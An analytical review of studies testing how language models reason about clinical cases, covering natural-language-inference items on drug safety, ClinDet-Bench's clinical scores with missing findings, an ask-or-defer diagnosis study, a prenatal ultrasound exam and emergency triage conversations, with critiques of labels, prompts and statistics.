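The premise "her eGFR is 25" entails that her eGFR is below 30, contradicts the statement that it is 60, and is neutral about whether she has diabetes. These labels correspond to True, False and Unknown in the QMFOL puzzles. The puzzles include every rule the solver needs, but here the reader has to supply rules from medicine, and people can disagree about which ones to allow.

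### Four kinds of inference

Jullien and colleagues wrote templates for four families of problems and filled in ten examples of each.

Causal attribution asks whether a result shows that a treatment worked. The effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y is the average outcome if everyone received it minus the average if nobody did:

effect = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

One item gives the result that 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine, followed by the statement that the drug speeds up healing. The study had no untreated wounds, so nobody can estimate the second term, the healing rate without treatment.

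In epistemic verification, the evidence conflicts with someone's opinion. For example, a woman has fever, flank pain, painful urination and *E. coli* in her urine, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. The statement that she has a urinary tract infection should still count as entailed.

Risk state abstraction requires weighing how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. In one item, 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and 3 had heart attacks. The item's statement is that the pain posed the highest risk. If risk is probability times severity, the heart attacks posed more risk as long as a heart attack is at least seven times as bad as a sore injection site.

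Compositional grounding, the family that includes the metformin item, asks whether a drug, dose, schedule, diagnosis and patient fit together. Two facts about the prescription are reassuring:

suits(metformin, type 2 diabetes) ∧ usual(1,000 mg twice a day, metformin)

Both are true, but neither is about her kidneys. Whether she benefits depends on the whole combination, and she may not benefit even if each pair is acceptable on its own. Jullien and colleagues hypothesize that LLMs check only the pairs.

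The metformin item states that the treatment "is expected to" improve the patient's blood sugar control, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The correct label in the answer key is contradiction. One response chose that label and cited lactic acidosis. Another chose neutral, because metformin is not known to protect the kidneys or, on its own, the heart. The second response missed the danger but did not accept the statement. The paper describes models as endorsing contraindicated treatments, which is a stronger claim than this example supports.

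### Knowledge probes and main scores

Each item came with two knowledge probes, statements that the model had to judge true or false. For the metformin patient, the true probe was that her dose is contraindicated because severe kidney impairment greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis. The false probe was that the dose is acceptable and does not increase the risk.

Six models answered each item ten times, both with and without a request to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when the prompt included that request.

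| Model | Causal attribution | Compositional grounding | Epistemic verification | Risk state abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 19 | 31 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 1 | 29 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 72 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 2 | 29 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 10 | 27 | 27 |

The models averaged 91.8 per cent on the knowledge probes. Jullien and colleagues report averages of 25 per cent on the main tasks and 4 per cent on compositional grounding, although their model-by-model figures for the main tasks average 21 per cent. They call the gap between the probe and task scores a dissociation between knowledge and reasoning.

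Guessing among three labels would score 33 per cent. A model that scores 4 per cent chooses a different label from the key almost every time, which cannot result from guessing. Llama, the smallest model and the worst on the knowledge probes, scored best on risk, probably because its answers were closer to random.

Consistency here is the share of a model's repeated answers to an item that give its most common label, so nine "neutral" answers out of ten give 0.9. The models averaged 0.87, while random guessing would average about 0.49 over ten tries, so they were evidently following some stable procedure. Jullien and colleagues infer that it was a set of shallow heuristics, such as treating "40% healed" as proof that a drug works. However, a model that interpreted the labels more strictly than the test's designers would also be consistent and score close to zero.

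### Is "contradiction" the right label?

The wound study example should be labeled neutral under the paper's own definition, because a study without a comparison group doesn't show that silver sulfadiazine speeds up healing, but the drug may still do so. However, the template for these items lists contradiction as the correct label, even though Jullien and colleagues treat neutral as correct for the same example elsewhere in the paper. This inconsistency makes the causal scores hard to interpret.

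The metformin item is less clear. The drug could lower the woman's blood sugar and still put her at risk of lactic acidosis, so her kidney disease does not make every part of the statement false. A doctor could reply that a patient can't be expected to benefit overall from a drug she must not take, which is a sensible reading of "expected".

The formal definition cannot settle the matter because it covers only situations that comply with treatment protocols, and none of those includes this prescription. Every statement about the patient is then both entailed and contradicted, just as "all unicorns are white" counts as true in modern logic because there are no unicorns.

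The prompts made a strict reading more likely. For the main tasks, they asked for the relationship between the statement and the premise, without defining the labels or mentioning medical knowledge. The prompt for the knowledge probes told the model to use medical knowledge. The probes also named the relevant fact, and many of the false ones contained giveaway phrases such as "no risk" or "completely ruled out". A model could do well on the probes by agreeing with whichever statement was more cautious.

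The compositional grounding task also lacked a control. Every item described an unsafe treatment, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 100 per cent. A better test would include the same woman with an eGFR of 90 to check whether the label changed.

Some responses are wrong under any reading. One labelled the urinary infection a contradiction because the physician disagreed, even though the same response called that diagnosis reasonable on the objective evidence. Another accepted that pneumonia was "ruled out" when it was only unlikely. Ten items per family are too few, though, to estimate how common such clear errors are.

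### What happened when models received the criteria

The same research group ran a larger test, with 200 items and some newer models, in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They added instructions for each family. For compositional grounding, models were to list the conditions, check how they affect one another and answer "contradiction" if any combination was unsafe. For risk, models were to weigh likelihood against severity. The table compares accuracy under an ordinary step-by-step prompt with accuracy when the researchers supplied the right instructions for each item.

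| Model | Compositional, ordinary prompt | Compositional, with instructions | Risk, ordinary prompt | Risk, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 93.8 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 56.9 | 81.5 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 24.7 | 96.4 |

The risk results show how much a missing criterion can matter. In one item, a man with severe back pain has numbness around the groin, cannot urinate and has weakness in both legs. These are warning signs of cauda equina syndrome, a nerve compression that can cause permanent paralysis. The statement to be judged is that he needs an emergency MRI. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered "neutral" because the scan might help but the diagnosis was uncertain. When the prompt included instructions to consider severity, the answer was "entailment".

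DeepSeek-R1 was also in the first test, where Jullien and colleagues concluded that such models lack the internal representations needed to combine clinical facts. Its rise from 18 to 94 per cent is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since prompt instructions don't change a model's weights. But the instructions may just have made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". If every compositional item was still unsafe, as in the original template, giving that answer more often would raise the score by itself.

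GPT-5.1 is much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, yet with the instructions it scored lower on the compositional items, at 2 per cent against 16. It may have read "neutral" strictly, a label the instructions also prescribed for anything the premise left unspecified. In a second pass, the model revised its answer under a rule against introducing guidelines that the premise did not state. That rule would exclude the metformin limit itself, but it cannot explain most of the failure, because GPT-5.1 had scored only 4 per cent before the second pass.

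Experts who labelled items for the larger test agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This makes it less likely that the labels were arbitrary, but a model might still be unable to work out the convention from an ordinary prompt. One item is much clearer than the metformin one. A man with rheumatoid arthritis takes 100 mg of methotrexate every day, and the statement is that this should improve his quality of life. His dose could kill him, because doctors prescribe the drug for arthritis once a week and in far smaller amounts.

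The wound study remains a problem in the larger test, whose instructions for causal items call for "neutral" when there is no comparison group. This conflicts with the answer key in the original template. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Natural Language Inference for Large Language Models*, a related paper by some of the same researchers (Jullien, Freitas and colleagues), found that prompt structure is a main factor in scores on clinical inference.

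### Warnings that stay when the patient changes

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) includes the control that the metformin items lacked. It tested 28 LLMs on questions in which a change to the patient's details should make a drug warning apply or stop applying. One rule is that older adults should take less tramadol, an opioid painkiller, if their creatinine clearance, another measure of kidney function, is below 30. The rule did not apply to a patient with only moderate kidney impairment, but a model still answered that the dose needed reducing.

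The models were better at applying safety rules than at dropping them when they didn't apply. They often kept a warning even after acknowledging that the patient did not meet the condition for it. This is what we would expect if they were responding to the cue "kidney disease" instead of comparing a number with a threshold. Models trained specifically on medicine were not consistently better.

These errors are the opposite of the metformin error, where the model failed to raise a warning. Both could arise if the wording of the prompt determines which association the model uses, with a question about reducing doses suggesting danger and a statement about better blood sugar control suggesting benefit. Nobody has yet tested this by using both wordings for the same patients.

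Models also fail to combine facts in tasks without the three labels. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) gave three models the case of a woman with asthma and pre-eclampsia. None of them stated that her asthma counted against labetalol, a common treatment for high blood pressure in pregnancy that can narrow the airways in people with asthma. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, includes cases where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked a documented allergy or failed to infer kidney impairment from laboratory values. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the errors still happen but not how often.

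Estimates of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it vary greatly with the method. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), eight models recognised 71 to 90 per cent of guideline recommendations but followed only 22 to 63 per cent in conversations. The gap was wider for safety-critical recommendations, which the models recognised more often but followed less often. Part of the gap must arise because recognising a recommendation is easier than raising it unprompted at the right moment.

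*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) used a narrower measure on a cancer benchmark. It counted cases where a model's written reasoning named the correct next step but its final decision was different, which happened in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items. The true rate could be higher, because the measure misses cases where the model could identify the correct step but never wrote it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, partly because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one.

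Missing knowledge seems to explain few of the worst failures. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the 100 lowest-scoring cases of each of six models. Among the leading models, 35 to 48 per cent of errors came from neglecting the patient's circumstances or failing to integrate them, and another 22 to 32 per cent from applying a guideline too broadly. Gaps in knowledge accounted for at most 8 per cent. GPT-4.1 wrote the error descriptions that the researchers sorted into these categories, so the exact shares depend on its judgement of the errors.

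### A prenatal diagnosis examination

An examination for physicians also allows knowledge to be compared with its use, with no dispute about the meaning of "neutral". *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs and two physicians in March and April 2026 on 125 questions from the exam that Chinese doctors must pass to perform prenatal ultrasound screening. The chief physician had more than 15 years of experience in the field and the attending physician had 5 to 8. The table gives the number of correct answers.

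| Question type | Questions | Chief physician | Attending physician | Grok-4 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 21 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Matching related concepts | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Several correct answers | 21 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Linked questions on one case | 47 | 44 | 36 | 45 | 42 | 43 |
| Case vignettes | 20 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
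| All | 125 | 112 | 100 | 106 | 105 | 107 |

ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on the matching questions. On the vignettes, which present a whole case at once, the best LLM scored 25 percentage points below the chief physician and the other two scored 35 points below. Guo and colleagues report a gap of "up to" 25 points, but 25 is the smallest of the three gaps. They conclude that LLMs have specialist-level knowledge but apprentice-level clinical reasoning.

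The attending physician scored 13 on the vignettes, within about one question of every LLM, which complicates that conclusion. The vignettes may therefore separate one very experienced doctor from everyone else, rather than people from LLMs. All three LLMs also beat the attending physician on the linked questions, which require reasoning about a case too. Guo and colleagues suggest that these questions help LLMs by dividing the case into steps, whereas a vignette leaves the reader to decide which details matter. That fits the larger improvement from explicit instructions in the inference test, but the examination did not present the same cases in both formats.

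The vignette test was also small, with only 20 questions. Guo and colleagues report that the chief physician did significantly better than every other participant, but the lead over Grok-4 was five questions. In the exact version of the statistical test they used, two equally good participants would differ by that much at least 6 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The models were not asked to reason step by step, and each answered every question only once, so its score might change on a second attempt.

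Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to LLMs predicting one token at a time, which they argue prevents a model from building an internal representation of a case as an expert does. Their experiment did not look inside any model. The preeclampsia trace in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against such a general claim, because that model combined several findings into a diagnosis that the prompt had not named.

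## Applying a clinical score when items are missing

Clinical scores avoid the dispute over what "contradiction" means, because arithmetic determines the right answer. A score gives points for certain findings and supports a decision once the total reaches a threshold. Doctors often use one before they know every finding, and sometimes the findings they have are enough to decide. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell when the known findings are enough.

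### The lowest and highest possible totals

One of the scores they used, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

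Suppose some items are missing. Let v stand for one way of filling them all in, S(v) for the resulting total and T for the threshold. The patient definitely meets the criterion if

∀v: S(v) ≥ T

and definitely does not if S(v) < T for every v. If there exists a v that reaches the threshold and another that falls short, nobody can give a verdict yet. Watanabe and colleagues call a case determinable if every v leads to the same verdict and undeterminable if not.

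Four missing yes-or-no items can be filled in 16 ways, but because the points are added together, two totals are enough to find the range of possible scores. S_min is the total if each missing item contributes the fewest points it can, and S_max is the total if each contributes the most.

- If S_min ≥ T, the answer is "met".
- If S_max < T, the answer is "not met".
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the answer is "unable to determine".

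Here are three men with atrial fibrillation. All are 65, so none gets a point for age.

- Adam has had a stroke, which gives him 2 points. His notes don't mention heart failure, hypertension or diabetes, which could add up to 3 more. His total is between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk whatever the missing answers are.
- Ben has never had a stroke, heart failure or diabetes, but nobody has recorded his blood pressure. His total is 0 or 1, so he cannot reach the threshold.
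- Carl has hypertension but no heart failure or diabetes, and his notes don't say whether he has had a stroke. His total is 1 if he hasn't and 3 if he has, so the verdict depends on the answer.

Adam's verdict is certain even though his notes lack three items, while Carl's is uncertain with only one item missing. The number of missing items is therefore a poor guide to whether the verdict is certain.

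### Results from eight models

A physician wrote 94 cases for 16 clinical scores for conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and liver disease. The physician started with 32 complete cases and removed information step by step to create 30 cases that were still determinable and 32 that were not. The models had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine".

To separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge, Watanabe and colleagues first asked each model to explain every score, then tested it only on the scores it had explained correctly. The number of these ranged from 11 for Llama 4 Maverick to all 16 for o3-pro. Of the three prompts they used, the base prompt asked only for a verdict, and another asked the model to think step by step. The cautious prompt also told the model to answer "unable to determine" if it was unsure, and warned that mistakes would get the user fined and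 imprisoned.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the base and cautious prompts.

| Model | Complete, base | Determinable, base | Undeterminable, base | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 | 11 | 85 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 | 32 | 89 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 | 34 | 97 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 100 | 67 |
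| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 | 57 | 86 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 57 | 93 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 | 64 | 62 | 86 |

All the models could apply a clinical score to a complete case. When missing items made the result impossible to determine, they often still gave a definite verdict, and the newer models were not consistently better than older ones such as GPT-4o.

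Prompting GPT-5.2 to think step by step raised its score on undeterminable cases from 11 to 57 per cent. Its low starting score was partly due to the settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no extended reasoning by default, and developers can adjust its temperature, which controls randomness, only when extended reasoning is off. Watanabe and colleagues set the temperature, so GPT-5.2 wrote out its reasoning only if the prompt asked it to. But the lack of reasoning cannot fully explain the low score, because o3-pro always reasons before it answers and still scored only 34 per cent with the base prompt and 38 per cent with the step-by-step prompt.

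The samples were small. GPT-5.2's step-by-step score of 57 per cent on undeterminable cases was 16 correct answers out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 75 per cent. In July, Watanabe and colleagues published a larger version with 188 cases. With the base prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 95 per cent on complete cases, 90 on determinable ones and 9 on undeterminable ones, much as before, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98, 98 and 53. But GPT-5.2's step-by-step score on undeterminable cases fell to 38 per cent. The main finding held up, but the benefit of chain of thought for this model looks much smaller than it did in February.

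The larger version also suggests that requiring the models to explain each score made little difference. Overall, the models answered 79 per cent of cases correctly for scores they had explained correctly and 77 per cent for scores they had explained wrongly.

### Can the models tell the cases apart?

A program could do well on much of this test without being able to tell whether the missing items could change the verdict. If it fills in each missing item with any possible value and adds up the points, it gets every determinable case right, because all the values lead to the same verdict. It gets every undeterminable case wrong, because it never abstains. A program that abstains whenever an item is missing gets the opposite result. Accuracy on either kind of case therefore means little alone, and it is more useful to compare how often a model abstains on each kind.

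By that measure, GPT-5.2 showed no sign of telling the cases apart with the base prompt. It abstained on 11 per cent of undeterminable cases and may have abstained on as many as 15 per cent of determinable ones. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, abstaining on 43 per cent of undeterminable cases and never on determinable ones. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 57 per cent of undeterminable cases and at most 7 per cent of determinable ones.

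These differences count against Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that models adjust how often they abstain overall instead of identifying which cases call for it. However, the physician made the undeterminable cases by removing more information, so a model could have identified many of them just from how much was missing. More cases like Adam's and Carl's, where the fuller record is the undeterminable one, would remove that cue.

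Urging caution reduced premature verdicts more than it increased unnecessary abstention. Across the eight models, the cautious prompt produced 20 more correct answers than the step-by-step prompt on undeterminable cases and 8 fewer on determinable ones. But moving from the base prompt to the step-by-step prompt improved the total for both kinds of case, so Watanabe and colleagues' claim that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases unnecessary abstention is too strong. They based it on a correlation across 24 combinations of model and prompt, which was −0.45 in the February version and no longer statistically significant in the July version (p = 0.097).

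### Filling in the blanks

The physician classified the 125 errors that the models made with the step-by-step prompt in the February version. In 102 of them, or 82 per cent, the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing item. In another 18, it had given too much weight to the fact that an item was missing, either by abstaining when the verdict was certain or by choosing the more severe verdict as a precaution. In July, filled-in values accounted for 186 of 245 classified errors.

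The design partly explains the high share of filled-in values. Judging from the models' scores, 102 of the February errors were on undeterminable cases. A model can get such a case wrong only by giving a definite verdict, and most ways of reaching one involve assuming something about the missing items. The written answers are therefore more informative than the count of filled-in values.

In one case, a 46-year-old man had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items and classes the disease as severe at 3 or more points. Four of his items were normal and the other four, all blood tests, were missing, so his total could be anywhere from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing tests and correctly wrote that at least three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then answered "not met" because the available results were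 normal. The case was undeterminable because three of the missing results could have been abnormal, but the model answered as if the question were about what was likely.

GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition. The baby had 7 points from four items, and the fifth, muscle tone, could add between 0 and 2. The total was therefore at least 7, which is in the normal range, so the baby met the criterion. GPT-5.2 scored the four items correctly but abstained because the fifth was missing, without checking whether it could change the answer.

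Asking the models to check their own work did not help. In a separate session, each model received a case with its earlier answer and judged whether the answer was correct. In the July version, GPT-5.2 marked 40 of its 56 base-prompt answers to undeterminable cases as correct, but only 2 of those 40 were.

### When silence means "no"

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that training to predict the most likely next token may bias LLMs towards plausible values. Another possibility is that the models follow a convention of medical notes, in which an omitted finding often means that nothing was wrong. The prompts included no instructions for handling omitted findings.

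Clinicians and medical researchers use this convention themselves. In *Standard practices in cardiac monitoring*, an intensive care nurse reports writing nothing down when the heart monitor shows no noticeable change. In *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality*, researchers gave the normal liver score to patients without a bilirubin result, because doctors usually order that test when they suspect a liver problem. They excluded patients with missing data for other organs.

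The convention can also mislead. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* points out that health records seldom distinguish a disease that doctors ruled out from one that nobody looked for. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* counted every unmeasured part of a severity score as normal and warned that the totals were probably too low.

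Patient records may be especially unreliable for two of the CHADS₂ items, hypertension and diabetes. *Impact of Real-Time Comorbidity Capture on Clinical Escalation and Harm Prevention* found hypertension in the records of 37 per cent of patients, where the researchers expected 78 per cent, and diabetes in 18 per cent, where they expected 53 per cent. The study had only 82 patients, and the expected rates may not have applied to them. Still, a doctor who assumed that Adam had no diabetes because his notes didn't mention it could easily be wrong.

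The convention would explain why a model might take Carl's notes to mean he had no earlier stroke and call his risk low. It fits the pancreatitis case less well, because Gemini's output stated that the four tests were missing. It would also help explain a contrast with the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered "Unknown" far too often. In a formal puzzle, whatever the premises leave out is unknown, but a reader of medical notes may reasonably assume that the writer would have mentioned a stroke. The two tests used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

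Even if the models were following a convention of treating unmentioned items as absent, their answers could still harm patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a relative's stroke risk may leave out an earlier stroke without realising that it matters, and a confident answer of "not high risk" gives them no reason to mention it. But the remedy would be different, because a model that follows this convention may only need an instruction not to, while one that can't consider every possibility needs better reasoning.

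### Spelling out the procedure

In the July version, Watanabe and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by giving the models the rule about lowest and highest totals and three worked examples using a related stroke score from outside the test set. All eight models then scored between 88 and 98 per cent on undeterminable cases and between 89 and 98 per cent on determinable ones. GPT-5.2 reached 96 per cent on undeterminable cases, up from 9 per cent with the base prompt.

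This improvement cannot come just from abstaining more often, because that would have lost the models marks on the determinable cases. DeepSeek-R1's rise on the drug and dose items, by contrast, might have come just from giving one answer more often. The models did abstain slightly more on complete cases, where accuracy was between 93 and 98 per cent.

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models can carry out the procedure but cannot come up with it on their own, and they describe this kind of inference as fundamentally difficult for current LLMs. However, the worked examples not only showed the procedure but also marked every unmentioned finding as "0 or 1", which instructed the models not to assume that such findings were absent. Testing a prompt with only that instruction would show how much of the gain came from it and how much from the procedure.

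The researchers also object that worked examples don't help patients and trainees, who may not know what information a score needs. This is true if users have to write the examples themselves. But the rule is the same for every additive score, so a developer could put it in the model's standing instructions, or a score calculator could apply it.

People also get better at judging whether they have enough information when they are taught to do it. *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts* mentions exam questions that ask whether the given facts are enough to solve a problem. The SAT, an American university admissions test, dropped these questions because coaching raised scores too easily.

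### How well would people do?

Watanabe and colleagues did not test clinicians but reasoned that human accuracy is "theoretically 100%" because the task follows a fixed rule. But people often fail to follow fixed rules, as a well-known puzzle about missing information shows. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

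The puzzle leaves out whether Anne is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Carroll reports in *Are You a Cognitive Miser?* that more than 80 per cent of people say the answer cannot be determined.

Like GPT-5.2 with the newborn, they stop when information is missing, without checking whether it affects the answer. Doctors who use CHADS₂ every week would probably do much better with Adam, Ben and Carl than most people do with this puzzle. But without a human comparison, the results cannot show that LLMs are worse than the people they would assist.

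### Asking for more evidence

A doctor who can't yet give a verdict can also find out more. In Carl's case, it would help to ask whether he has had a stroke. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models this option with 50 synthetic patients who had 49 different conditions between them. They showed each model a quarter of each patient's record, then half, three-quarters and all of it, which made 200 situations. Each time, the model could choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. They did not tell the model how much of the record they had shown it.

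The table gives the percentage of situations in which each model chose each action. The last column covers only the 50 situations where the model had already seen the full record, so there was nothing left to ask for.

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Hand over | Ask, with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 2 |

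At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of these differences may come from the models' settings, because GPT ran with its reasoning switched off while the other two used their defaults. It is also unclear which model behaved best, because the dataset specifies the right diagnosis but not the right action.

Qwen had no way of knowing that the record was complete, so its requests for evidence that did not exist are not clear evidence that it failed to recognise a complete record. A real doctor might also want a scan or a blood test that these synthetic records never contained. Qwen's behaviour was more informative when it could only diagnose or abstain. With the full record, it then diagnosed 44 of the 50 patients and got 35 right. Yet when it could ask for more evidence, it did so in half of these cases, even though it had the same record.

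The questions Qwen chose were not clearly useful either. In 105 situations where it asked for more evidence and some was available, Yang and Wu compared the item it chose with one picked at random. Qwen then diagnosed correctly 44 per cent of the time with its own choice and 38 per cent with the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the two items differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome in 16 cases, a worse one in 16 and no difference in 49.

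Being able to ask questions also reduced Qwen's correct diagnoses from 105 to 78 over all 200 situations. It didn't make Qwen much safer, since wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30. Choosing a good question requires working out which missing facts could change the answer, a step the models often skipped with clinical scores.

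## Emergency triage as a conversation unfolds

Triage nurses in an emergency department decide who needs care first. A clinical score has a fixed list of items, but a triage nurse has to work out what matters while the patient is still talking. The nurse hears the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), asks about symptoms and history, and measures vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Any answer can change how urgent the case is, so triage is a good test of whether a model integrates evidence as it arrives.

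### Five levels of urgency

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention immediately? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk of getting worse quickly, confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
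3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4. With two or more, the nurse goes on to the last question.
4. Does there exist a vital sign in the danger zone? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92 per cent. If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

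Suppose a 60-year-old man has moderate stomach pain and will need blood tests and a CT scan. He is level 3 if his pulse is 88 and nothing else is abnormal, but level 2 if his pulse is 118, so a pulse reading given late in the conversation can change his triage level. The rules also leave room for judgement, for example about which tests he will need, and nurses may decide that a slightly fast pulse doesn't justify level 2.

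### Why a distant error costs more

Plain accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Yet if a patient needs resuscitation, calling her level 2 may cost her minutes, while calling her level 5 could kill her. Quadratic weighted kappa (κ) takes this into account by squaring the distance between the assigned level and the reference level:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared distance over all patients. D_chance is what that average would be if the same assigned levels were shuffled randomly among the patients. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

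Here are four ways of triaging five patients whose true levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Assigned levels | Exactly right | D_observed | D_chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.94 |
| 5, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1 of 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.46 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

The top two rows each contain a single mistake, but κ falls to 0.20 in the row where the sickest patient is put at the back of the queue. In the third row, no patient is placed ahead of a sicker one, yet κ is only 0.46 because the levels cluster in the middle of the scale. A middling κ can therefore result from avoiding the extreme levels as well as from misjudging who is sicker.

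### Six models at five checkpoints

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on conversations between a nurse and a patient. Privacy rules make real triage conversations hard to obtain, so the study used 425 that LLMs generated from patient records and 50 that two emergency clinicians wrote. Most of the records came from MIMIC, the Boston hospital database. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) explains that the ESI level in MIMIC is the one the triage nurse assigned, so the reference answer for these conversations is one nurse's judgement.

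The researchers stopped each conversation at five checkpoints and asked the models for an ESI level at each one. The first checkpoint came after four utterances, enough to cover the chief complaint, and the others after 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the remaining turns. The prompt included the ESI rules. For comparison, the models also read complete records, with the complaint, symptoms and vital signs in one text. The table gives κ for runs with extended reasoning switched off.

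| Model | Complete record | Simulated, opening only | Simulated, whole | Clinician-written, opening only | Clinician-written, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.639 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.561 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.562 | 0.544 |
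| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.614 |

Every model did much worse on the simulated conversations than on complete records, and reading past the opening did not help. As they read more, both Qwen models got worse by more than chance would explain, while the other four showed no clear change. The models mostly assigned level 2 or 3, even to patients at level 1. They agreed with one another far more (κ of 0.71 to 0.73 on average) than with the reference levels, so a vote among them would not fix the errors.

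Scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B did about as well on these as on complete records, although the patients were different. This counts against the paper's claim that every model does worse in conversation on both sets. However, the clinician-written set is too small to support a firm conclusion, and the paper describes it inconsistently. It reports 50 conversations in one place and 40 in another, and an average length of 24.8 utterances, which is outside its reported range of 16 to 22.

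### Deleting, moving and shuffling turns

To find out which turns the models relied on, Srirag and colleagues altered the simulated conversations and measured the change in κ. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Alteration | Change at the first checkpoint | Change at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the opening exchange | −0.21 to −0.03 | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Move the opening exchange to the end | same as deleting it | −0.03 to +0.01 |
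| Shuffle the turns | −0.25 to −0.09 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| Delete the first half of the later turns | about 0 | about 0 |

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. The first column fits this, since the models did worse early on when they could not see the complaint. The last column fits less well, because once the models had the rest of the conversation, deleting the opening made no clear difference for three of the six, and shuffling made no clear difference for any. If whatever came first had determined the decision, shuffling should have changed the final results too.

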